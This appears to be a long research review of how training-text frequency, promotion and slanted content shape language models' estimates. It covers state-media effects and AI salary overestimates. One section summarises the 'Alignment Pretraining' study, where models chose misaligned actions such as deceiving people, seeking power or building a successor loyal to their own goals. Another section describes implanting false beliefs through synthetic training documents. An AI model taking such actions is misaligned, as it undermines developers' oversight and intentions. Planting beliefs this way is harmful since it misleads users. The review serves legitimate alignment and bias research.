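Larger models were better at the comparisons, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked the items more accurately than those from some much larger models, yet both made worse choices. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only fame, co-occurrence and position to predict each language model's choices. For the smallest language models, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the models' own numbers.

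The researchers then looked at questions where the numbers and the surface cues pointed to different answers. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the two numbers tended to be much further apart when the choice followed the numbers than when it followed the cues. The difference was about 0.79 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, compared with only about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models also tended to follow the cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. They seem to use their numbers mainly when those are reliable enough to decide the answer, whereas small models use shortcuts even when they have good numbers. The analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't prove that reliable numbers cause a model to use them. If the pattern also holds for heavily promoted topics, fame should matter most for poorly documented quantities,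 such as what a typical buyer of a cryptocurrency earned.

Letting three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of step-by-step reasoning before they answered also raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their choices agreed with their own numbers more often, by nearly the same amount. In the two larger models, the effects of fame, order and co-occurrence became negligible. In the smallest, the effects of fame and co-occurrence stayed about the same, while the effect of order shrank but remained large.

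Reasoning did not make the numbers reliable. In some of the written reasoning, the answer came first and figures were then supplied to justify it. In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked which was lower, Mount Davis (979 metres) or Grand Colombier (1,534 metres). When asked directly for the heights, it had given 2,160 and 1,686 metres, which would put them in the wrong order. In its reasoning it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres, and it correctly chose Mount Davis, although its height for that mountain was still 51% too high, down from 121%. A model that passes a test of comparisons may therefore still give poor estimates.

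### How the shortcut arises in training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to test whether it causes a preference for famous things. Page views cannot show this. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with artificial sentences that stated which of two countries was larger, and tested the models at intervals during training. France and Brazil are a useful test pair because the corpus behind the OLMo-2 models mentions France about three times as often, but Brazil has about 15 times the area.

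The models typically went through three phases. They first chose whichever country they had seen more often, then chose by position in the prompt, and finally chose the larger country. When artificial sentences made up 0.01% or less of the training text, the models never learned to compare areas and kept choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly.

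In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. Chan and colleagues trained further models on passages selected so that every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the artificial sentences were balanced as well. These models also learned the correct comparison sooner. The experiment is causal evidence that uneven exposure produces this preference. However, selecting passages to even out the counts also changes what the text is about, for example by replacing some text on American politics with articles on fruit in Madagascar, and the researchers did not control for that.

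The same phases appeared in the OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and learned from natural text alone. At the earliest public stage of the 32B model's training, mention counts were the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 tests. These included eight of the nine tests that asked for the smaller item. In those tests the more-mentioned item is usually the wrong answer, so partial knowledge of the right answers would not produce this pattern. By the end of training, the 13B and 32B models had learned to compare the areas of countries, but the 1B and 7B models had not.

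The preference for frequent names did not disappear completely. Until late in training, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often. If some of this preference remains in finished models, that would be consistent with the modest risk ratios for fame that Lehmann and colleagues found. But the experiment changed only how often countries appeared, not the tone of the text, so it provides evidence about exposure but not about slant.

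### Where exposure makes models more accurate

Frequent mentions can also make a model more accurate. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, a public corpus, and gave addition and multiplication problems to models trained on it. One of these models, GPT-J, got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right after seeing two worked examples. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers tested than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, its overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

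Some of the gap may arise because common numbers such as 10 are also easy to multiply by. But GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, though the two numbers are almost the same size. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Multiplication also differs from most questions about figures on hype topics, because a model can calculate a product but has to recall most of those figures from memory.

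In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) found that how often names appear in training text affects whether models recognize facts about them. They used the training corpus of the OLMo models to find pairs of names, one common and one rare. The models generally recognized facts about siblings, spouses, neighbouring places and twin towns more often when the common name came first. For example, one model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

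*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of exposure and recall. It tested 38 models or model versions, asking each for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked the titles, authors, years and other details against databases, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score from 0 to 1. In 94.4% of their ratings, human reviewers agreed with the automated check on whether a reference was real.

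Smith and colleagues fitted this equation to 16 models of known size:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The estimates are 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. If a model's expected score on a topic is 0.50, ten times as many publications would raise it to 0.61, while ten times as many parameters would raise it to 0.81. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency added another 18 percentage points.

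Scores rose with the number of publications in 37 of the 38 models, though the relationship was very weak in some. Large models also scored much lower on some topics than on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size and the most accurate overall, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

The number of publications is an imperfect stand-in for exposure, because finding ten relevant references among 32 is harder than finding ten among 1.2 million, however often the training text mentions them. Citation counts offer further evidence. The references that small models recalled correctly were mostly famous ones, while larger models also recalled less-cited work. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with larger models needing fewer repetitions of a fact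 to learn it.

When small models could not recall a reference, they often gave a common name or title instead. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B produced an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Frequent material in training text can therefore lead to wrong answers about rare things, even though it improves answers about common ones.

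These studies support the hypothesis that more mentions make a model more accurate, but they tested it under favourable conditions, because nearly every text that mentions a border or the title of a book gets it right. If thousands of pages about a promoted topic repeat a wrong figure, the same mechanism could make a model better at recalling the error. Repetition can also raise a model's confidence in popular wrong answers, which matters for the correction methods discussed later. Smith and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their equation holds for numerical quantities.

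### Frequency effects on probabilities

A model can mishandle probabilities even when the prompt contains all the numbers needed to calculate them. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about, for example, a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and measured the probability each model assigned to each colour as the next word. GPT-4o gave red 99.7%, when the correct figure is just over 50%. On these problems and similar ones about trees or occupations, always putting 70% on the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the 12 post-trained models did.

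Post-training made the models more likely to answer with one of the valid options, but it also concentrated their probability on a single option. The entropy, or spread, of their probabilities fell to about half of what the problems required.

Swapping the colour names also changed the result, although the names were unimportant labels. With the same numbers of marbles, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour when the prompt mentioned white first, and the first-mentioned colour when white came second. In tests that swap in the name of a hyped industry, a difference could likewise come from a quirk of the word rather than from promotion. Such tests need several names of each kind, in different positions.

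Lovering and colleagues also looked up how often the numbers themselves appear in a public corpus of 3 trillion tokens. For models without post-training, a bigger difference in frequency between the two numbers went with worse calibration, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 on the marble problems. For the four GPT models, all post-trained, a bigger difference went with better calibration (−0.40 to −0.61), while results for other post-trained models varied. The reversal may arise because numbers with very different frequencies also tend to differ in size. A model that puts almost all the probability on the color with the larger number is nearly right when there are 99 red marbles and 2 blue ones, but badly wrong when there are 99 red and 98 blue. The correlations may therefore partly reflect the sizes of the numbers rather than their frequency in text.

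These are next-word probabilities, not stated percentages. They also concern numbers the model has just read, so they show a fault in how models use information rather than in what they have learned about a topic.

### How much models know about unfamiliar quantities

Many questions about hype topics concern figures that appear on few pages, such as the average funding of a certain kind of start-up. Renda and colleagues used figures like this in *OpenEstimate*. They filtered public data on salaries, company finance and health by randomly chosen conditions, then calculated 178 averages and other statistics that are unlikely to appear in any training text. One was the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. To estimate it, a model had to combine information about companies, countries and sectors.

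The models' knowledge was much more useful in some of the three fields than in others. The researchers compared the central estimates of o4-mini, one of the better models they tested, with estimates from five or 30 randomly drawn records. Compared with five records, the model was closer to the truth for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Compared with 30 records, it was closer for only 9% of the salary statistics but still 51% of the finance statistics, presumably because company funding varies so much that even 30 records give a poor estimate. Combining the model's estimates with five records still gave a better answer than the records alone about 70% of the time in each field.

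Confidence varied by field too. In finance, the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, whereas about 1.3 would be enough for a well-calibrated normal distribution. For salaries, the models tended to be underconfident. A model's uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on health statistics, but not necessarily on finance or salaries.

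All the model families tended to overestimate. If their predictions were well calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of the predicted distributions, but more than a quarter did in all three fields. The benchmark does not separate hyped sectors from others, so when a model overestimates an AI company's funding, the cause could be promotion or just the model's general tendency to guess high. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

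### What mention counts leave open

In the corpus that Chan and colleagues used, the number of times a country is mentioned has a correlation of 0.62 with its area, when both are on logarithmic scales. A model that gave every country's area exactly would produce estimates with the same correlation with exposure, although every signed error would be zero. People write more about large countries, tall mountains and valuable companies, so even an accurate model should show a link between exposure and high estimates. Bitcoin, for example, gets more coverage than most other cryptocurrencies and is also worth more.

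A more informative measure would be the correlation between exposure and signed error. If a model overestimates often-mentioned assets and underestimates obscure ones of the same true size, fame is probably inflating its numbers. None of the studies above reports this correlation. Lehmann and colleagues come closest, since their balanced questions separate fame from true size, but they measured which item a model chose. Their separate analysis of the models' numbers used only the size of the errors, not their direction.

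How often text mentions something is also a poor guide to how common it is, as with deaths in the news. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the same skew in text generally, with likely events underrepresented and unlikely ones overrepresented. Researchers can detect this skew only by comparing mention counts with an outside record. The section on health covers a similar comparison for diseases in a training corpus.

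Even a perfect count of mentions would not measure whether the text is favorable or critical. A thousand pages promoting a coin would give it the same exposure score as a thousand calling it a fraud or a thousand listing its daily price. For the invented asset described earlier, swapping the numbers of promotional and sober documents would change a model's most likely answer from 60% to 5% without changing the number of mentions.

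## Experiments that add slanted text to the training data

A model may give high figures for a promoted topic because of promotional text, its post-training, a general tendency to guess high, or the wording of the question. Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes, since any two models differ in many ways. Researchers can isolate the effect of the text by training copies of the same model on different documents, then post-training and questioning them all in the same way. Any difference in the answers, beyond chance, must come from the documents.

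Adding promotional documents changes both the amount of text about a topic and its slant, so the experiment also needs comparison texts. Comparing the promotional documents with the same amount of neutral text on the topic isolates the effect of slant. Training on random documents shows the effect of extra training alone. Chan and colleagues varied only how often countries appeared. The experiments below vary the content of the text, but none measures a signed error, which is how far a model's number is above or below the true value.

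### State-coordinated news in China

The closest test of volume and slant together is about politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of news that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

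They first looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Human checkers judged that at least 85.6% of these matches involved copying, usually of passages rather than whole articles.

About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Slanted text can therefore make up a large share of the documents on one topic even when it is a small share of the whole corpus. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites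 would remove few of them.

Commercial models have probably learned from such text too. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to suggest memorization.

To test the effect of the text, the researchers continued the training of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. Three copies each received 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, from one of three sources:

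- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in broad topic, year and length
- random Chinese web pages of similar length, with no detectable state-coordinated text

They saved each model after every 6,400 examples and post-trained every saved version on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, most of them in English. Each version then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China, its institutions and its leaders. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. If it chose the new answer 50% of the time, that would mean no overall change.

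After training on 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text raised the score, but the scripted articles raised it most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 examples of web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted examples answered that China is a democratic country.

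Even random web pages raised the score, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text of any kind. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence about slant, because the two sets contained the same amount of text on similar subjects. However, they were matched only roughly, by topics as broad as "business and finance", so they may have covered different events. The unscripted news was also state-controlled, so a comparison with neutral reporting might have shown a larger difference.

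The 80% is a share of answers, and a slightly more favorable answer counts as much as a complete reversal. It does not measure how much the answers changed, so it cannot be converted into a percentage error on a salary or a return.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that commercial models train on state text mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this model trained almost entirely on state text. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of the Chinese text on sensitive topics, but agreed that the experiment only demonstrates a plausible mechanism. The added documents also came last in training, when text tends to have more influence. The main result held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the language of the questions can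 offset some of the slant.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. If state-coordinated news has influenced commercial models, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide their original language, and had nine research assistants pick the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

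With a language model as the judge and a slightly different set of questions, the figures for China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The larger models were not less affected. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users and when they repeated the main audit with the newest models available at publication.

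They also tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. This is a correlation, and press freedom is also correlated with many other things, including wealth. People may also write warmly about their own country without the state telling them to. The audits are useful mainly because their results match what the training experiment would lead us to expect.

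The paper's supplement reports a smaller audit of numerical answers. The researchers asked models in local languages how many months old a child should be for each vaccine dose, and compared the answers with official schedules from 59 countries. They concluded that public health text also influences models, especially where one country accounts for most of a language's speakers. This result links national text to the numbers models give, but it is not evidence about slant because the text is an official schedule.

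*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, could support similar experiments with other governments' media. It also cites earlier evidence that a small amount of politically biased data added in post-training, after the model's initial training, can shift its positions across topics.

### Stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied the training text about AI, which is itself a heavily promoted topic. They tested whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes a model choose such actions. Researchers call these actions misaligned, and call actions that follow the developers' intentions aligned.

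The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 scenarios, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI acted well in about half of the documents and badly in the rest. The researchers left the other 1,503 scenarios without documents to see whether the effects spread to them.

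The experiment used four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
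| Ordinary text plus about 1% on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The models in the last two rows were trained on the same amount of added text but with opposite slants, and their results differ by 42 and 34 percentage points. If adding text about AI had the same effect whatever its content, both models' results would have moved in the same direction from the first row. The difference is strong evidence that content matters separately from volume.

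Documents about aligned AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points in the matching scenarios, while those about misaligned AI raised it by only 6 points and had no effect on the other scenarios. One possible reason for the difference is that the ordinary text already contained many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more changed little. The filter that removed discussion of AI had flagged 9.30% of the main corpus, far more than the 1% that the researchers added. If promotional text works the same way, more praise for an already heavily praised topic might also have little effect.

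All four models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a standard prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on stories of aligned AI. About two-thirds of the original 36-point gap remained. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was now less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behaviour that post-training discourages. Post-training may therefore shrink or even reverse the effect of slanted text.

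In another version, the researchers added the documents about aligned AI only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many tokens. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout training.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They also measured a choice between two actions rather than a number. Promotion of topics such as cryptocurrency or diets could have a smaller effect than stories about AI, because a model that answers as an AI may apply those stories to itself.

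### Learning how common each number is

A more basic experiment tested whether a model trained on numbers learns how often each one occurs. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers from zero to two million, written out in words and drawn from several known distributions. They measured how far each model's probabilities were from the original distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

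| How likely each number was | Divergence early in training | Divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Larger numbers steadily more likely | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Probability rises and falls every ten numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Probability rises and falls every three numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Clustered tightly around one million | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The last row has high values even though a graph of that model's probabilities was close to the original, because the measure is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. The only real failure was the three-number cycle, where the trained models gave all numbers about the same probability. A number's wording doesn't show whether it is divisible by three, but it does show its place in a ten-number cycle, since 22 and 32 both end in "two". This fits the earlier point that a model can distinguish promotional pages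 from official ones only if their wording differs.

The models also gave too much probability to the numbers from one to ten and to multiples of ten, and most of all to "one", even when all numbers were equally likely. These numbers occur inside many longer ones, such as "one hundred and five", which led the models to overestimate how often they occur alone. Ranga and colleagues suspect that models trained on ordinary text have a similar bias. If so, a model might favour a return of 10% or 100% for any asset, promoted or not, and a test of the effect of hype would need a comparison topic with figures in the same range.

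These results support the claim that a model learns how often things, including numbers, appear in its training text. The experiments used tiny models and numbers that were not tied to any topic, so they do not show how a model would answer a question about salaries or returns.

### Conflicting claims

Most real corpora contain both exaggerated and accurate figures. Krestnikov trained models on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and also tested what happens when the false claims contradict each other. In every test, half of the solutions were correct, while the errors in the other half followed one, two or as many as ten false rules.

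With one false rule, a very small model ranked the correct solution above a false one in 47% of test pairs. The figure was 79% with two false rules and 90% with ten. It rose because the false solutions' share of the total probability was split among more of them, not because the model increasingly preferred the truth. The correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

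The same arithmetic applies to the invented asset from earlier, with its 800 promotional and 200 sober documents. If all the promotional documents give a return of 60%, a model that reproduces the corpus's frequencies will most likely answer 60%. If they give ten different inflated figures, in 80 documents each, the most likely answer is the true 5%, though the model still puts 80% of its probability on inflated figures. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would then be right, but the average of many randomly sampled answers would still be much too high.

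Errors did more damage when a model could predict them. In Krestnikov's larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the problem contained a learnable clue to which wrong answer would follow.

It is less clear whether models favor a reliable source over a majority that contradicts it. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition could outweigh credibility, but it tested texts in a prompt, not training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested training and found only a small advantage for text marked as reliable.

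### Implanted figures and warnings

One of the false claims used in *Believe It or Not* is that cakes bake at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, so the signed error is +29%. For each false claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training.

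They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake temperature, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Across 24 false claims, the trained models generally answered in line with the documents, except where a claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. Their answers mostly stayed consistent with the claim even when the prompt included a warning that their recent training had contained something false, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of a single text.

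This is evidence that a repeated false figure can affect other estimates that depend on it. An inflated figure for investment returns could similarly distort a model's estimate of someone's retirement savings. But the researchers recorded only whether an answer matched the false claim or the true one, not how far any estimate moved. The added documents also all agreed with each other, unlike most coverage of a heavily promoted topic.

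As described earlier, warnings at the top of the false documents had little or no effect when the claim was plausible. A debunking article may also have little effect if it repeats the 60% return to deny it. An article that gives the true return instead of repeating the false one adds support for a competing figure. For the invented asset with 800 unanimous promotional documents, a model that copied the corpus would need more than 600 further documents giving the true figure of 5% before that became its most likely answer.

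Tice and colleagues found more encouraging results. Many of their documents about aligned AI described a system that considered a misaligned action and rejected it, and adding these documents worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Articles that explain why a promoted figure is wrong and give the right one might work similarly. None of these experiments measured how many such articles it takes to offset a given amount of promotion.

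### The missing experiment

A direct test of hype would have to separately vary the amount and slant of training text on one topic, then measure how far the model's estimates are too high or too low. The topic could be pay in an occupation with official records but little coverage, such as elevator repair. A second occupation, such as boilermaking, could serve as the comparison, and the two would swap roles in half of the training runs.

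The added documents would be either plain or enthusiastic in tone, and would contain no pay figures, accurate ones or figures 30% too high. That makes six kinds of document. Each could come in doses of 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000, a range that includes the doses that changed models' answers in the studies of Chinese news and implanted claims. Ordinary web pages would make up the rest of the text, so that every model trained on the same total amount. Four comparisons would then separate the possible causes:

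| Comparison | What higher estimates in the first case would show |
|---|---|
| Plain text without figures, against no added text | Volume alone raises estimates |
| Enthusiastic text without figures, against plain text without figures | Praise raises estimates even when it contains no number to copy |
| Inflated figures, against accurate figures in the same tone | False figures raise estimates |
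| A large dose of inflated figures, against a small dose | Volume strengthens the effect of slant |

The effect of the documents would be the change in signed error for the promoted occupation minus the change for the other one. If the error rose from +4% to +12% for elevator repair and from +4% to +6% for boilermaking, the effect would be 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. Subtracting the second occupation's change removes any general shift from the extra training.

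The researchers would ask each question in several wordings, request 90% intervals to measure overconfidence, and test each model before and after post-training. They would also ask about quantities that the documents never mention, such as the number of job openings, to see whether praise for an occupation changes the models' estimates of those too. The results would help distinguish between the four hypotheses about fame, accuracy, slant and post-training. Further runs could add different numbers of debunking articles.

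Such an experiment need not take much computing time. Tice and colleagues report that each of their full training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI processor. Their short extra stage used 1 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for a full run, so by proportion it would take roughly 36 hours. Six kinds of document, three doses, two occupations and three repeats make 108 runs, or about 4,000 processor hours. Text at the end of training can have an unusually large influence, so the researchers would then need to repeat the most important comparisons with the documents spread through a full training run.

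## Estimates about AI jobs and AI degrees checked against official records

None of the training experiments measured how far a model's number was from the truth. Government records of pay and degrees make this possible for artificial intelligence. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, by Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, compares models' estimates with such records. The October 2026 version covers 11 models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and seven open models. The researchers examined only the models' answers and not any training text, so their results can show whether numbers about AI are too high, but not whether promotional coverage is the cause.

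### Recommendations

The researchers first asked the models for advice about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the top-five lists and usually came first when it appeared. This measures how prominent AI is in the models' advice but not whether the advice is wrong, because no official record shows which five fields are best to study.

The prompts also favoured fashionable answers because they asked for the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options "right now" or "at present". Naming what is in fashion answers such a question reasonably well. Some of the start-up prompts asked for software ideas, where AI is an obvious suggestion.

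In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand and showed how much such wording can matter. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the models' most common pick after recommending brands differed from the brand they named most often. A neutral request, such as "Name five fields of study", might likewise produce fewer mentions of AI.

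### Salaries in matched jobs

The salary test used applications that US employers file with the Department of Labor before hiring foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are for jobs that need specialized knowledge. Each application gives the job's title, official occupation, location and pay. Trabelsi and colleagues took approved applications for full-time jobs from the fiscal years 2023 to 2025. One of the 11 models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored each job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated work on AI or machine learning. Titles that scored 70 or more counted as AI and those that scored 30 or less as non-AI, and the researchers dropped the rest. A human expert who saw only the titles agreed with 190 of 200 labels.

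The researchers then grouped the records into blocks that shared the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry code, full-time status and official wage level, a four-step scale based on a job's requirements. From each block they drew equal numbers of AI and non-AI jobs. This gave 2,004 records in 655 blocks, 495 of which contained just one AI job and one non-AI job.

Each model saw the job's title, occupation, city, state, industry code, number of positions and year, and returned one figure for yearly pay. It did not see the employer, the wage level or the true wage. The signed error, as a percentage of the official wage, averaged +11.03% for AI jobs and +3.51% for the others. To compare jobs only within their blocks, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

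e_im = β × AI_i + μ_m + γ_b + ε_im

Here e_im is the signed error of model m on record i, AI_i is 1 for an AI job and 0 otherwise, μ_m and γ_b are baselines for each model and each block, and ε_im is the remaining error. The estimate of β, the extra error on AI jobs, was 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81), or about $11,300 for a job with an official wage of $150,000.

Other methods gave similar results. The gap was 8.55 points when each block contributed only one pair, and 7.71 points when Qwen3.6-27B, which had labelled the titles, was left out. All 11 models had a positive gap, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash had by far the largest, at 18.9 points. The other ten averaged about 6.4 points, a figure the paper does not report.

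The models had to answer in at most 16 tokens, with no step-by-step reasoning or as little as their settings allowed. In the two larger models that Lehmann and colleagues tested, reasoning made the effect of fame negligible. The salary gap might also shrink if the models could reason first or search the web, as many chatbots now do. Each model gave a single figure with no interval, so the test measures bias and not overconfidence.

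### Changing only the job title

Matched jobs can still differ in ways the records do not show, so the researchers also ran a name swap. For each of the 495 blocks with one AI job and one non-AI job, they paired each job's details with both titles, which made 1,980 prompts per model. The details of an AI job in Seattle, for example, would appear once with its own title and once with the title of its non-AI partner.

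For each pair of prompts, the researchers took the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. They averaged these differences over all models and pairs to get δ, then converted it to a percentage:

change = 100 × (exp(δ) − 1)

The AI title raised the models' estimate by 10.17% (interval 8.99% to 11.35%). Official wages were only 2.66% higher for the AI jobs than for the jobs they were paired with. The models' ratio was therefore 7.32% higher than the official one (1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.0732).

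Because only the title changed, this is strong evidence that AI titles raise the models' salary estimates. But Trabelsi and colleagues note that the test does not isolate the word "AI", since they swapped whole titles. If a pair were "Machine Learning Scientist" and "Data Analyst", a model might estimate a higher salary for the first partly because scientists usually earn more than analysts.

Researchers could also swap in titles that sound equally specialized but get little promotion, such as "compiler engineer". If those also raised estimates by 10%, the cause would be specialization, not AI. Testing titles from other promoted fields, such as "blockchain engineer", would show whether the effect is specific to AI.

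### What the official wage can hide

Whether the models' response to AI titles is an error depends on how well the official wage reflects real pay. Trabelsi and colleagues say their true value is the prevailing wage, which the US Department of Labor's *PERM, H-2B, H-1B, H-1B1, E-3 and CW-1 Programs* defines as the average wage of similarly employed workers in an occupation and area. An employer must pay an H-1B worker at least the higher of this wage and what it pays its own workers with similar skills and qualifications.

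The Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), a proposed rule change, explains how officials calculate the figure. They assign a job to an official occupation, find that occupation's pay in a national survey for the area, and choose one of four levels based on the experience, education and supervision the job requires. The levels are at about the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay in the occupation. The survey does not record skill differences among workers in the same occupation, and it leaves out year-end bonuses.

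These rules create a problem for the salary test, though this is an inference from the rules and not a finding of either source. Suppose a machine learning engineer and an ordinary programmer work in the same city, and officials class both as software developers at level II. Their prevailing wage from the survey is then identical, even if employers pay the machine learning engineer 15% more. The study matched jobs on occupation and level, which removed most of the ways a real premium for AI work could affect the official figure. A model that correctly included the premium in its estimate would therefore appear biased.

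The recorded premium of 2.66% is therefore weak evidence of how much AI skills raise pay. The researchers matched on state but not city, so the premium could arise because the AI jobs were more often in expensive cities. Employers may also take the prevailing wage from a private survey, which might list AI jobs separately, so the records could include a little of the real premium.

The table shows what the models' 10.17% response to AI titles would mean under different real premiums. Only the second row comes from the study, and the others apply the same division to invented values.

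| Real pay premium for the AI title | Models' excess over the real premium |
|---|---|
| 0% | +10.2% |
| 2.66% | +7.3% |
| 5% | +4.9% |
| 10% | +0.2% |
| 15% | −4.2% |

The models' estimates of the pay difference are accurate if jobs with AI titles pay about 10% more than the jobs they are matched with, but too low if the true figure is 15%.

The Department of Labor argues that its current method does not adequately reflect the labour market. It reports that 63% of the applications it approved in fiscal year 2024 were at the two lowest wage levels. This could explain why the models overestimated pay for both groups of jobs, since they did not know the wage level and may have given figures nearer the middle of the market. It would not explain the gap between the groups, which had the same mix of levels. The Department wrote this to support a plan to raise all four levels, so it had a reason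 to stress how low they are, but that does not affect its description of how it calculates them.

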